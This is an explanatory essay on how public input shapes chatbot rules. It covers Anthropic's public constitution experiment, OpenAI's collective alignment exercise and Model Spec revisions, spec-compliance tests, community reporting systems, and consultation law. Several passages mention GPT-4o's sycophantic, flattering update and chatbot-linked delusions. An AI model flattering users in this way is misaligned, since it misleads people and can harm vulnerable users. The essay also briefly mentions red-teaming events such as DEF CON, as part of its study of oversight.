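The scores in the last two rows of the table come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo is a rating system from chess that converts wins into points. A model with a lead of *d* points should win a proportion 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the comparisons, so a lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of them. On harmlessness, people therefore preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more often, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

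The paper describes this result inconsistently. Its table labels the scores "harmfulness", which would make the higher score worse. Its discussion calls them harmlessness scores, but then concludes that people found Anthropic's version slightly "more helpful". The scores most likely measure harmlessness, because that fits the description of what the raters did. If so, the public's rules made the model slightly worse, or made no difference, on the measure closest to safety.

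The researchers also looked for differences in conversation. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists are sure it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model was also more likely to argue against legalising murder when asked about it, and the other model was more likely to decline to discuss it. Two of the researchers wrote these questions to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often an ordinary user would notice any.

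### What one pair of models can show

The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not tell how much of the difference between the models was due to chance. Because training involves some randomness, two models trained on the same constitution can turn out differently. The researchers reduced this problem by using the same random seeds (the numbers that determine the computer's "random" choices) for both models, but the training runs still diverge once the constitutions lead to different choices between answers. Training several models on each constitution would show whether models with different constitutions differed more than models with the same one usually do.

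The public model did better on all nine dimensions, but these results are not independent. They all measure the same two models, so a single accident in training could affect every one of them. This makes the results less conclusive than nine independent coin tosses, which would all favour the public model only once in 512 times.

Even if the public constitution did reduce bias, public input might not have been necessary. The two constitutions differed in style as well as content, and describing good behaviour may simply work better than warning against bad behaviour. The researchers could have tested this with a third constitution, written by Anthropic's staff in the public's style and with the same emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. But the constitution Anthropic's staff had already written lacked a specific focus on accessibility, so consulting the public gave them an idea they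 had missed, even if they could have thought of it themselves.

Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how well each model followed its constitution, and they did not study whether public input reduced harm to users. Their experiment is still the best evidence that a developer can use rules collected from the public to train a measurably different model, with no apparent loss of ability.

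The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one. It did add one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3. The experiment did not test the effect of adding a single principle, which is a much smaller change than replacing the whole list.

### Asking people to rank answers

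When OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, it invited the public to send feedback for two weeks. By February 2025 it had also run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits these studies with some of the changes in the updated version.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more systematic exercise. Just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Participants judged sample answers instead of writing rules. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, and wrote criteria for a good answer. One request, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, a saved copy of OpenAI's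 page, was for a "steamy novella" about a honeymoon in Santorini.

Ranking answers avoids the vagueness of statements such as "AI should be respectful", because participants can see exactly what they are choosing. The drawback is that OpenAI chose the requests. Anthropic's participants could raise subjects that nobody at the company had thought of, as some did with disability. A refuge worker in OpenAI's exercise could have explained how stalkers find people only if one of the requests was about finding someone.

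OpenAI then compared the participants' preferences with the Model Spec, which most participants had probably never read. It gave the Spec to an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers by how well they followed the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

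The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the participants agreed with each other. If 80 per cent of people preferred the same answer in every pair, even the best possible rules would match people's choices only 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI could not raise the figure by rewriting the Spec. Two people picked at random would then agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If people were instead almost unanimous, 80 per cent would mean that the Spec often went against a clear consensus.

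The Spec may not account for all the agreement, either. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so it might have predicted many of the participants' choices without the Spec. One test would be to rerun the ranking model without the Spec and measure how far agreement falls. Outsiders could try this too, because OpenAI has published the participants' responses.

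### From rankings to changes in the Model Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

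The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But OpenAI wants to consult many more people in future, and no researcher could read a million people's responses. The automated method used the same ranker to find problems and to approve solutions, so a change might succeed because it suited how that ranker interprets the Spec. Consulting more people would not fix this. OpenAI says the results can depend on which model does the ranking.

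OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing the participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, other changes already under way, and risks that the rankings could not reveal. OpenAI was less likely to accept a change to its highest-level rules, which users and business customers cannot override. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and refused the rest. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since the participants had no say in the review.

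One change that OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's page, gives the old and new wording. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the exercise with several improvements in the version of 12 September 2025, and the new wording is in the October version. In an example accompanying the new wording, the model agrees to write a speech supporting an election candidate.

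This is a clear path from a survey to a published rule, but the rule hardly changed. OpenAI distinguishes between clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already meant, and changes of principle. The new text on political content looks like a clarification. The October version also has an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people as outdated and harmful. That example may also have come from the exercise, since participants and the ranker had disagreed about criticism of pseudoscience, among other subjects.

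OpenAI did not adopt two more far-reaching proposals. According to OwnYourAI, many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because someone could use this to target individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was sympathetic but postponed the change until it had worked out safeguards. The October version of the Spec barred both. In one of its examples, the model refuses to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions*, part of its rules for users, still prohibit individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

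On both subjects, the participants wanted a more permissive model than the company did. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation, for example without weighing erotica against the safety of children. Similarly, someone who ranks one persuasive letter may find it harmless or even impressive, but does not see what would happen if a campaign sent ten million of them, each aimed at a different voter's fears. Ordinary raters in the DICES experiment were also less cautious than Google's experts, and users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. People reading a single answer can judge well whether it insults them, but are badly placed to notice a harm that comes from scale or builds up over time. A developer that wants advice on such harms needs to explain what is known about them, then ask about them directly.

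OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals. Suppose a participant ranks a speech praising a candidate above a refusal. She may think the chatbot should write speeches for any candidate, like this particular candidate, or find refusals annoying. The new rule reflects her wishes only in the first case. Her written explanation might help, but OpenAI concedes that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed change and its effects. It could have done this without much difficulty by showing some participants the old and new wording, with an answer that each would produce, and asking which they preferred.

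### Whether a new rule changes the model

Changing a sentence in OpenAI's Model Spec does not automatically change ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. Training may lag behind the latest version, teach a model something that contradicts the Spec, or leave it unprepared for a situation nobody foresaw.

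*SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit in which outside researchers tested how closely 16 models from six companies followed their developers' own specifications. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Model Spec 79 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule that OpenAI reworded after consulting the public.

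OpenAI has since published its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It uses 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counts as following the Spec. GPT-4o passed 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn that newer models should be expected to do somewhat better, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader and may have favoured its own understanding of the Spec.

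These scores cannot show whether the public's suggestions changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5 came out before OpenAI revised the Spec in September 2025, and the later model scored about the same, but the overall score covers hundreds of rules unrelated to the exercise. There are 596 conversations for 225 rules, or fewer than three per rule on average, which is enough to spot a model that always breaks a rule but far too few to detect a modest change.

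OpenAI could test whether the new wording on political content changed the model's behaviour by training two copies, one with the old wording and one with the new, and asking both to write speeches for a range of candidates. Suppose the copy with the old wording refused 10 per cent of the time and the other refused 5 per cent. Researchers would need to send about 430 requests to each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance. Sending those requests would cost little compared with training the models.

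Comparing ChatGPT before and after September 2025 would not show whether public input changed its behaviour, because OpenAI made other changes to the Spec in the same update. One of these replaced flat refusals with safe completion, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can. A fall in refusals of political requests could have come from that change alone.

### Public input in 2026

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in October and December 2025 and in August 2026. It describes new guidance on delusions and mania, on teenagers, and on requests based on false claims, but does not credit any of it to another exercise like the one in 2025. In March 2026 the company said it was still investing in collective alignment and many changes over the years had come from public feedback. That feedback includes online forms and published criticism as well as surveys. People who write to a company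 about its chatbot are likely to be unusually interested or angry, so their complaints can reveal faults but are a poor guide to what most people want.

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic still decide what goes into their companies' specifications. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final text. At Anthropic, Carlsmith is one of the people who have written Claude's constitution, and he discusses how to write such documents in a Yale Law School lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

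Public input has changed the rules for models that people use: Anthropic added a principle and OpenAI revised some wording. The published tests do not show whether either change altered a released model's behaviour. Anthropic's experiment makes it plausible that more public input would have a noticeable effect, but the company has not reported trying this on a released model.

The exercises also covered only a small part of what AI companies decide. Participants could say how a chatbot should answer a question, but not whether the company should release it or how much risk was acceptable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials settle such matters without having to answer to voters. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development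 and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Rewording a constitution or a Model Spec would not meet the demand for a pause. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's organisational and governance decisions, and they worry that it could distract people from those decisions.

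## Can input from particular communities shape a general-purpose model?

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked roughly 1,000 members of the public how a chatbot should behave. Many calls for participation concern smaller groups who know one setting well, such as refuge workers, the patients of a clinic or the speakers of a minority language. A general-purpose model has to work in all these settings, and its developer may have no connection with any of them.

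*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that building a model for general use limits how much power particular communities can have over it, a limit it calls the "participatory ceiling". The paper reviews how developers and researchers have involved outsiders in foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products), and grades each method on a scale of consultation, inclusion, collaboration and ownership. Rating answers, writing rules and red teaming all fell within the two lowest levels, consultation and inclusion. Participants gave opinions or joined discussions, while the developer decided what data to use, what the model was for and whether to release it. One of the few projects that tried to give participants more power was UbuntuAI, a proposal for African artists to build a shared dataset of their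 work and license it for payment.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to influence

Part of the argument is that local knowledge is about particular uses. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom, including which pupils would copy from it. Most of that knowledge doesn't help if a company asks her whether a chatbot should care more about "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions". Suresh and colleagues cite studies in which people reacted differently to AI systems in abstract exercises than in realistic tasks.

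This problem is serious before release, but less so afterwards. By the time OpenAI consulted clinicians, it knew that people were talking to ChatGPT about suicide, so it could ask about those conversations rather than abstract values. A general-purpose model can also learn to respond differently to someone in crisis and to a novelist writing about a crisis, so it doesn't need one rule for every use.

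The number of uses is harder to deal with. A company consulting people in 100 fields and 50 languages would have 5,000 groups to meet, which would take almost ten years at ten groups a week. Some groups would also want opposite rules.

The other part of the argument is that the developer answers to no particular community. Companies answer mainly to their shareholders, but Suresh and colleagues don't think public ownership would solve the problem, because a university, a government or an open-source project would still be a central body making decisions for everyone else.

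This describes the public-input exercises well, since employees at both companies made the final decisions. But a law or a court can make a company answer to someone, as the New Mexico order made Meta answer to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Even that order required only consultation, so it stays below the ceiling.

The review shows that developers had rarely shared power by early 2024, but it doesn't show that they can't. The ceiling also applies only to participants' power. Their input can still be useful, because people can change a decision without having a vote, as in Denver.

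### A shared layer for one field

Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer, which they call the subfloor, between the general-purpose model and the products built on it. The name comes from the level surface that carpenters lay over a foundation. Organisations in one field, such as healthcare or journalism, would use the subfloor to share data, tests, rules and adapted models. Charities, unions, local governments or advocacy groups could own it. The people at each hospital or newspaper would first decide whether they wanted a tool, and if they did, the organisation would build its own on the subfloor.

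One example is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. It may misunderstand a dialect, repeat a stereotype about a group of patients or record something that a patient wanted to keep private. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to know enough about each clinic's patients to prevent these problems, and a single clinic is unlikely to have enough recordings to do so.

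Patient groups could help adapt a speech-recognition model to the people they serve. A group in a mostly Black community might collect recordings of African American speech and ask Black midwives which mistakes would be most dangerous in maternity care. A group serving Asian American immigrants might do the same for its members' accents, with particular attention to mental health. Together, the groups would further train a shared model on the recordings, then test it for the errors each had identified. A hospital could review the results, add tests for its own patients, and let anyone decline to have the tool in the room.

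Pooling helps because a single clinic may see too few errors to detect a pattern. Suppose the tool gets a medicine wrong in 4 per cent of appointments with speakers of one dialect and 2 per cent of other appointments. A clinic that checks 50 appointments of each kind should expect two errors in the first group and one in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If 40 clinics pool their checks, they should expect 80 errors and 40, and chance would almost certainly not explain a gap that large.

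Suresh and colleagues discussed this example and two others, on journalism and banking, with an expert in each field, but all three are hypothetical. They acknowledge that an adapted model inherits faults from the model underneath, and that it is unclear who is responsible when one of those faults hurts somebody. They also acknowledge that a layer that covers something very broad, such as the whole English language, could become another central authority, and that the work takes time from people who may have little to spare.

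Another weakness of the layer is that its rules apply only to products built on it. A network of refuges could write rules for a chatbot that advises survivors, but a stalker looking for one of them would use an ordinary chatbot. To protect survivors in hiding, the refuges would still have to influence the general-purpose model.

Stalking victims could publish a set of tests and press developers to run it. In the journalism example, publishers and writers act through a union to demand payment for training on their work, because one writer alone has too little leverage. Stalking victims, unlike writers, mostly have nothing that developers want, so they would depend more on publicity or the law.

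### Collecting reports from people who use AI

Another approach is to collect people's experiences once they are using a system. Jessica Dai, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this "public feedback for AI". In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) reasons that members of the public have important things to say about AI but decision-makers rarely listen, whereas evaluations do influence decisions. Turning public feedback into evaluations might therefore give people more influence. This approach also avoids part of the problem of generality, because people report uses they have just experienced instead of having to imagine them.

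*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. People affected by a particular system, who might include users' relatives, report bad experiences. An organisation combines the reports over time to see what the system is doing, and certain results lead to action, such as withdrawing an update.

Combining the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which has to reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. The American system for reporting vaccine reactions, by contrast, checks for reactions that occur unusually often, and has revealed side effects doctors did not know about.

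*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) instead proposes a system for independent researchers, with a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith testing, and a centre that sends each report to every company affected. This suits a flaw that one expert can demonstrate, but a pattern that appears only when forty people describe similar experiences needs something more like the vaccine system.

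Without such a system, a company's response may depend on publicity. Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread quickly on X, and OpenAI withdrew it. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, but their posts drew no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X served as a rough count of how many people had the problem, while the Reddit posts came across as individual stories. They concede that the delusions were also harder to fix. A harm that affects few people, or looks unremarkable in a screenshot, may never attract attention.

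Their paper argues for reporting systems but does not test one. It leaves open who should run them. A developer could investigate and fix a problem quickly, but could also ignore it. An outside organisation could apply legal or public pressure, but would know less about the system and could not change it.

### What reports can reveal

A large number of reports from one group may mean that its members suffer more harm or that they complain more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to reason about this by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Their reasoning comes down to this formula:

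relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of population) ÷ *b*

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. *b* is the group's number of reports per harmful incident, also divided by the average.

Suppose a group makes up 5 per cent of a chatbot's users but files 15 per cent of the reports. If its members report as readily as everyone else, *b* is 1 and they suffer harm at three times the average rate. If they report twice as readily, they suffer harm at 1.5 times the average rate. If they report three times as readily, they are at no greater risk than average. Nobody can work out *b* from the reports alone, so someone has to assume an upper limit for it.

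Dai and colleagues turned this into a statistical test that someone can repeat after every new report without making false alarms increasingly likely. They tried it on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the version, the test singled out men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Researchers later confirmed that young men were at higher risk, but Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for.

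The researchers also simulated complaints from people in real American mortgage records. The tests generally found groups that lenders had turned down unusually often despite their healthy finances. One version of the test needed from about 400 to more than 16,000 complaints, depending on who complained and how large an imbalance the researchers were testing for.

A chatbot company may be unable to work out a group's share of the population. It can estimate how many of its users are under 25, but it has no way to count the people in hiding whose former partners use its product.

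The most relevant test of public feedback on a chatbot is *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which used software to sort 137,154 Reddit posts by topic. Discussion of using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7 per cent of posts in January 2023 to 3 per cent in November 2025, and the rise began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A program monitoring the posts as they arrived could have raised an alert on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update. OpenAI had already mentioned emotional reliance as a possible risk that August, but the alert would have provided evidence of a trend.

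The researchers ran the program with hindsight and chose therapy as a topic to follow. The program never raised an alert about therapy when it used topic categories learned from the earliest posts. With later categories, it raised one, but at about the same time it would also have raised an alert about posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT, which might not have seemed important. More posts about therapy also don't necessarily mean more harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts.

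Users may ask for something that harms them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30 per cent of the posts complaining about the change involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. OpenAI's research had classed only 1.9 per cent of messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. The complaints show how much GPT-4o mattered to some people, but not whether keeping it would have been good for them. Dai and colleagues do not say what OpenAI should have done.

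### Who counts as the public?

People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit represent only part of the public. Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people who avoid chatbots have little reason to post about them. Dai acknowledges that usage records also leave out why someone turned to a chatbot and what happened afterwards. Researchers can ask about this in a survey, but academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Dai is unsure how such low pay affects who takes part, and trusts polls only as a rough gauge of mood.

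Some scholars would rather choose people by lottery and give them time to discuss an issue. The essay *AI and Democratic Publics* describes their claim that a large enough random assembly can represent the whole public and draw on its varied knowledge, with less polarisation than ordinary politics. But a lottery will often miss a small group altogether. If one adult in 500 is hiding from a former partner, a random assembly of 100 people has an 82 per cent chance of including no one in that position.

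The choice of whom to consult can decide the answer. Suppose the chatbot company asks whether its model should refuse every request for a private person's home address. Suppose also that one adult in 100 has been stalked, and that 90 per cent of them would say yes, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. In a representative sample, about 31 per cent would say yes, so the company would probably keep answering some requests. On a panel of stalking victims, 90 per cent would say yes. If the company invited anyone to reply, and victims were 50 times as likely to do so, the result would be about 50 per cent, though a campaign by debt collectors could lower it.

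None of these percentages is the right one by itself. Victims know more about how people misuse an address, but the wider public includes tenants and court officials who would lose a legitimate service. The company could ask victims what harm a ban would prevent and ask the other groups what they would lose, then show both sets of answers to a representative sample before asking it to choose. An open invitation is more useful for finding problems the company hadn't thought to ask about.

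A reporting system open to everyone may serve some people badly. The people with the most to report may not trust the organisation running it, or may not know that an AI system was involved. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the systems they propose would help marginalised groups organise around their own concerns or merely add their reports to everyone else's.

### Finding faults or debating them

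The task organisers set also affects what people can contribute. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, tried to make leading language models misbehave. The White House had announced that the models' developers would take part. Each successful attack produced a request and a bad answer, which a developer can count, add to a test or try to fix.

The organisers of a February 2024 event in Greenwood, Tulsa, took inspiration from DEF CON but put more emphasis on working together. Participants attacked models and explored how AI might be useful in important areas of Black life. This gave them more room to discuss what they wanted from the technology as well as its faults.

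Finding faults works best when people already agree on what a fault is. If the chatbot company has a rule against giving out private addresses, a refuge worker can show that the parcel story bypasses it. The company may fix that without asking whether its chatbot should search for private individuals at all. A discussion between refuge workers, tenants and court officials could address that question, and the participants might change their minds after hearing each other. But they might fail to agree, and a company can ignore a general objection more easily than a reproducible fault.

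This disagreement about the public's role is older than AI. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could know enough to judge the details of every public issue and wanted experts to have a larger role. The philosopher John Dewey thought that experts could not govern well unless the public could tell them what it needed. Lippmann's doubts are reasonable for deciding how to train a classifier, but less convincing for deciding who should be able to find a stranger's home, because engineers have no special knowledge of how to weigh one person's safety against another's convenience.

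### Sharing decisions throughout development

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, propose that citizens, specialists and developers make decisions together throughout a project. Their lifecycle has five phases: co-framing, co-design, co-implementation, co-deployment and co-maintenance. In co-framing, the participants agree on the problem to solve, draw up a first list of risks and plan who will take part later. The proposal includes shared checkpoints and a community veto, which would put it near the top of Arnstein's ladder.

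The proposal draws on 76 publications and four three-hour workshops in Montréal in 2024. The participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil society advocates. They consistently argued that the communities affected by an AI system should make the decisions about it, though nobody attended mainly as an ordinary resident or user. One participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

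Mushkani and colleagues propose the lifecycle, compare it to existing ethical frameworks and summarize the workshops, but they do not report a trial of it. Other researchers have tried similar methods on narrower systems. Mushkani and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, in which people involved in a food donation service helped design the algorithm that matches donations with recipients. In a project like that, everyone knows what the system is for and roughly whom it will affect.

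A community veto would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a single product, because so many communities could claim a veto. If 100 communities each had an independent 2 per cent chance of using theirs, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would block the model. With a single product, the patients of one hospital could reject a note-taking tool without taking it away from other hospitals.

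## Whom do companies consult, and what makes them listen?

A company can share decisions with a community only if it first consults that community. Most companies that build AI ask for opinions from outside the development team, but usually from the people who will buy or use the product.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, and left out guidance written by companies. They sorted the documents' reasons for consulting people into five benefits, then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. The table shows how many organisations expected each benefit and how far Kallina and colleagues think current practice delivers it.

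| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting power over decisions towards affected people | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, but for few groups |
| Foreseeing risks | 22 | Medium, but for few groups |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, and for few groups |

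The last column shows the researchers' judgement and does not measure harm. Greater trust is also an odd goal, since it protects people only if the system is trustworthy.

### Who gets asked, and when

Most survey questions were about one system the participant had worked on, so that participants would describe what happened rather than what they thought should happen. Typical end users were involved in 58 per cent of cases and experts in the relevant field in 23 per cent. Although 32 per cent of participants said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11 per cent reported involving such people. Similarly, 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent reported involving the public.

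At least about two-thirds of the people whose system affected non-users did not involve them, and at least six in seven of those whose system affected the public did not involve the public. These are minimums because they assume that everyone who involved a group was working on a system that affected it. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference in how teams treated the public.

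Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 per cent) and testing how easy the product was to use (41 per cent). Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement happened in the later stages, once there was something to show. None of the ten had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Managers or a corporate customer usually set the purpose, and only three interviewees had then checked it with outsiders.

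If the chatbot company worked this way, a refuge worker would first see the chatbot when it was already a prototype that could search for people. She could suggest a warning or a stricter refusal, but it would be late to ask whether it should look up private individuals at all.

The sample is a weak guide to the largest AI companies. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so they filtered for related skills such as coding and asked applicants about their experience. The participants were mostly men in the United Kingdom. Engineers may also not know whom their company's policy staff have met, which would make consultation look rarer than it is.

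The invitation probably also biased the results in the other direction, because it mentioned stakeholder involvement and so attracted people who were interested in it. Kallina and colleagues expect that other practitioners involve stakeholders even less. Similarly, Groves and others (2023), whose earlier study of commercial AI labs Kallina and colleagues summarise, interviewed practitioners who already favoured public participation. These practitioners knew the recommended methods but had rarely seen their employers use them, and they blamed the time and money required.

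### Why some people's views count for more

The survey also asked why teams consulted people. Over half wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, and 41 per cent wanted the product to fit customers' expectations better. Only 11 per cent wanted to give affected people some say. These motives explain much of the gap between users and non-users, because users who dislike a product may stop paying for it, an option that non-users such as stalking victims don't have.

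Stakeholders can also give answers that a company does not want. Eight interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said management would act only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

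That is one employee's account of one company, but something similar happened at Meta. Safety staff warned about romantic chatbots, and the company changed its rules after a journalist called. In both cases, the people with the information had no power over the decision, and publicity gave managers a reason to care.

Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 academic papers about software built with outside participants, and most of those projects did not let participants influence the main objectives either. Academic researchers also have plans, deadlines and funding they would rather not renegotiate. Removing the profit motive might therefore make developers more willing to consult people without making them willing to give up control.

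People can sometimes make a company listen even when it hasn't consulted them. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) gives the examples of Hollywood writers, who went on strike over the threat AI posed to their jobs, and Reddit moderators, who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's dealings with AI developers. Both groups had leverage because they did work that a company needed. People in hiding lack that leverage, and organising in public could also endanger them.

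### Is consultation a form of public relations?

If companies mostly consult people when it helps the business, a consultation about ethics may just be marketing. Critics call it "participation-washing" when a company publicizes a consultation but gives the participants no influence. The charge is associated with Sloane and others' paper *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*.

Ajmani and colleagues suggest a way to recognise the problem. In their version of Arnstein's ladder, people must first understand what they are taking part in, then be free to refuse, and finally be able to affect the outcome. The first two steps are not enough. In some projects the paper cites, participants had been properly informed and had consented, but researchers still tried to "fix" their opinions instead of learning from them.

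Partnership on AI advises developers to tell participants in advance what they can influence, pay them for their time, and report back on what changed. For example, the chatbot company might tell refuge workers that it will reconsider how the chatbot handles requests for addresses, but not whether the chatbot can search the web. The workers could then decide whether the meeting is worth a day away from the refuge. If they attend, the company would pay them and later send them a list of their suggestions, with its decision on each and the reason.

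The list of accepted and rejected suggestions is the most useful part because outsiders can check it. If the company accepted twelve easy suggestions and rejected the three that would have delayed the launch, the workers would have evidence for the charge that the consultation was public relations. OpenAI did part of this after its 2025 Model Spec exercise by explaining which kinds of proposals it had rejected.

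A company can still define the scope so narrowly that nothing important is up for discussion. But a consultation held for a bad motive can produce useful information and reduce harm. A company that meets refuge workers purely for publicity may learn that stalkers pose as couriers, and an engineer who hears this may fix the problem.

### What the law requires

The law gives companies another reason to listen. In the survey, 28 per cent of participants said legal requirements were one reason their team consulted people, and those participants ranked it second in importance. But complying with the law can mean consulting lawyers rather than the people affected. Participants involved the legal team more often than any other in-house group, and one interviewee described asking experts for "their professional OK".

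Many of the provisions on stakeholders in European and American rules encourage involvement rather than require it. Kallina and colleagues quote a line from the EU's AI Act about promoting "stakeholders' participation" in the design of AI systems, but it comes from the chapter on codes of conduct, which companies adopt voluntarily. The Act does require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, but Arnstein ranks informing as the lowest form of tokenism. The Act also requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. The preamble suggests involving representatives of the affected groups in that assessment, but the article itself does not require it.

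The EU has a code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test these models, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These evaluators are technical experts, so a developer could meet the commitment without consulting anyone the model might harm.

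The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit. Here too, the advice to involve users, affected groups and civil society is in the non-binding preamble.

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, comes closest to imposing a general duty to consult. A company planning a risky use of personal data must first assess the effects and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it is, or of their representatives. This could cover someone in hiding whose address is in a chatbot's training data, even if they have never used one. But the company can argue that asking was not appropriate, and the regulation lets it protect its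 commercial interests and security.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, recommends in its voluntary risk management framework that companies collect feedback from people outside the development team and act on it. American courts can impose binding duties after something has gone wrong, as the New Mexico judge did by ordering Meta to consult a child protection organisation.

Together, these rules would probably allow the chatbot company to release its product in Europe without speaking to any refuge workers, as long as it could justify not asking them. Kallina and colleagues want lawmakers to close this gap by requiring an assessment at the very start of development. The company would have to report how it chose the system's purpose and how people at risk influenced that choice. The assessment would cover a stage at which none of their interviewees had worked with outsiders, but the developer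 of a general-purpose model would again struggle to list everyone at risk.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

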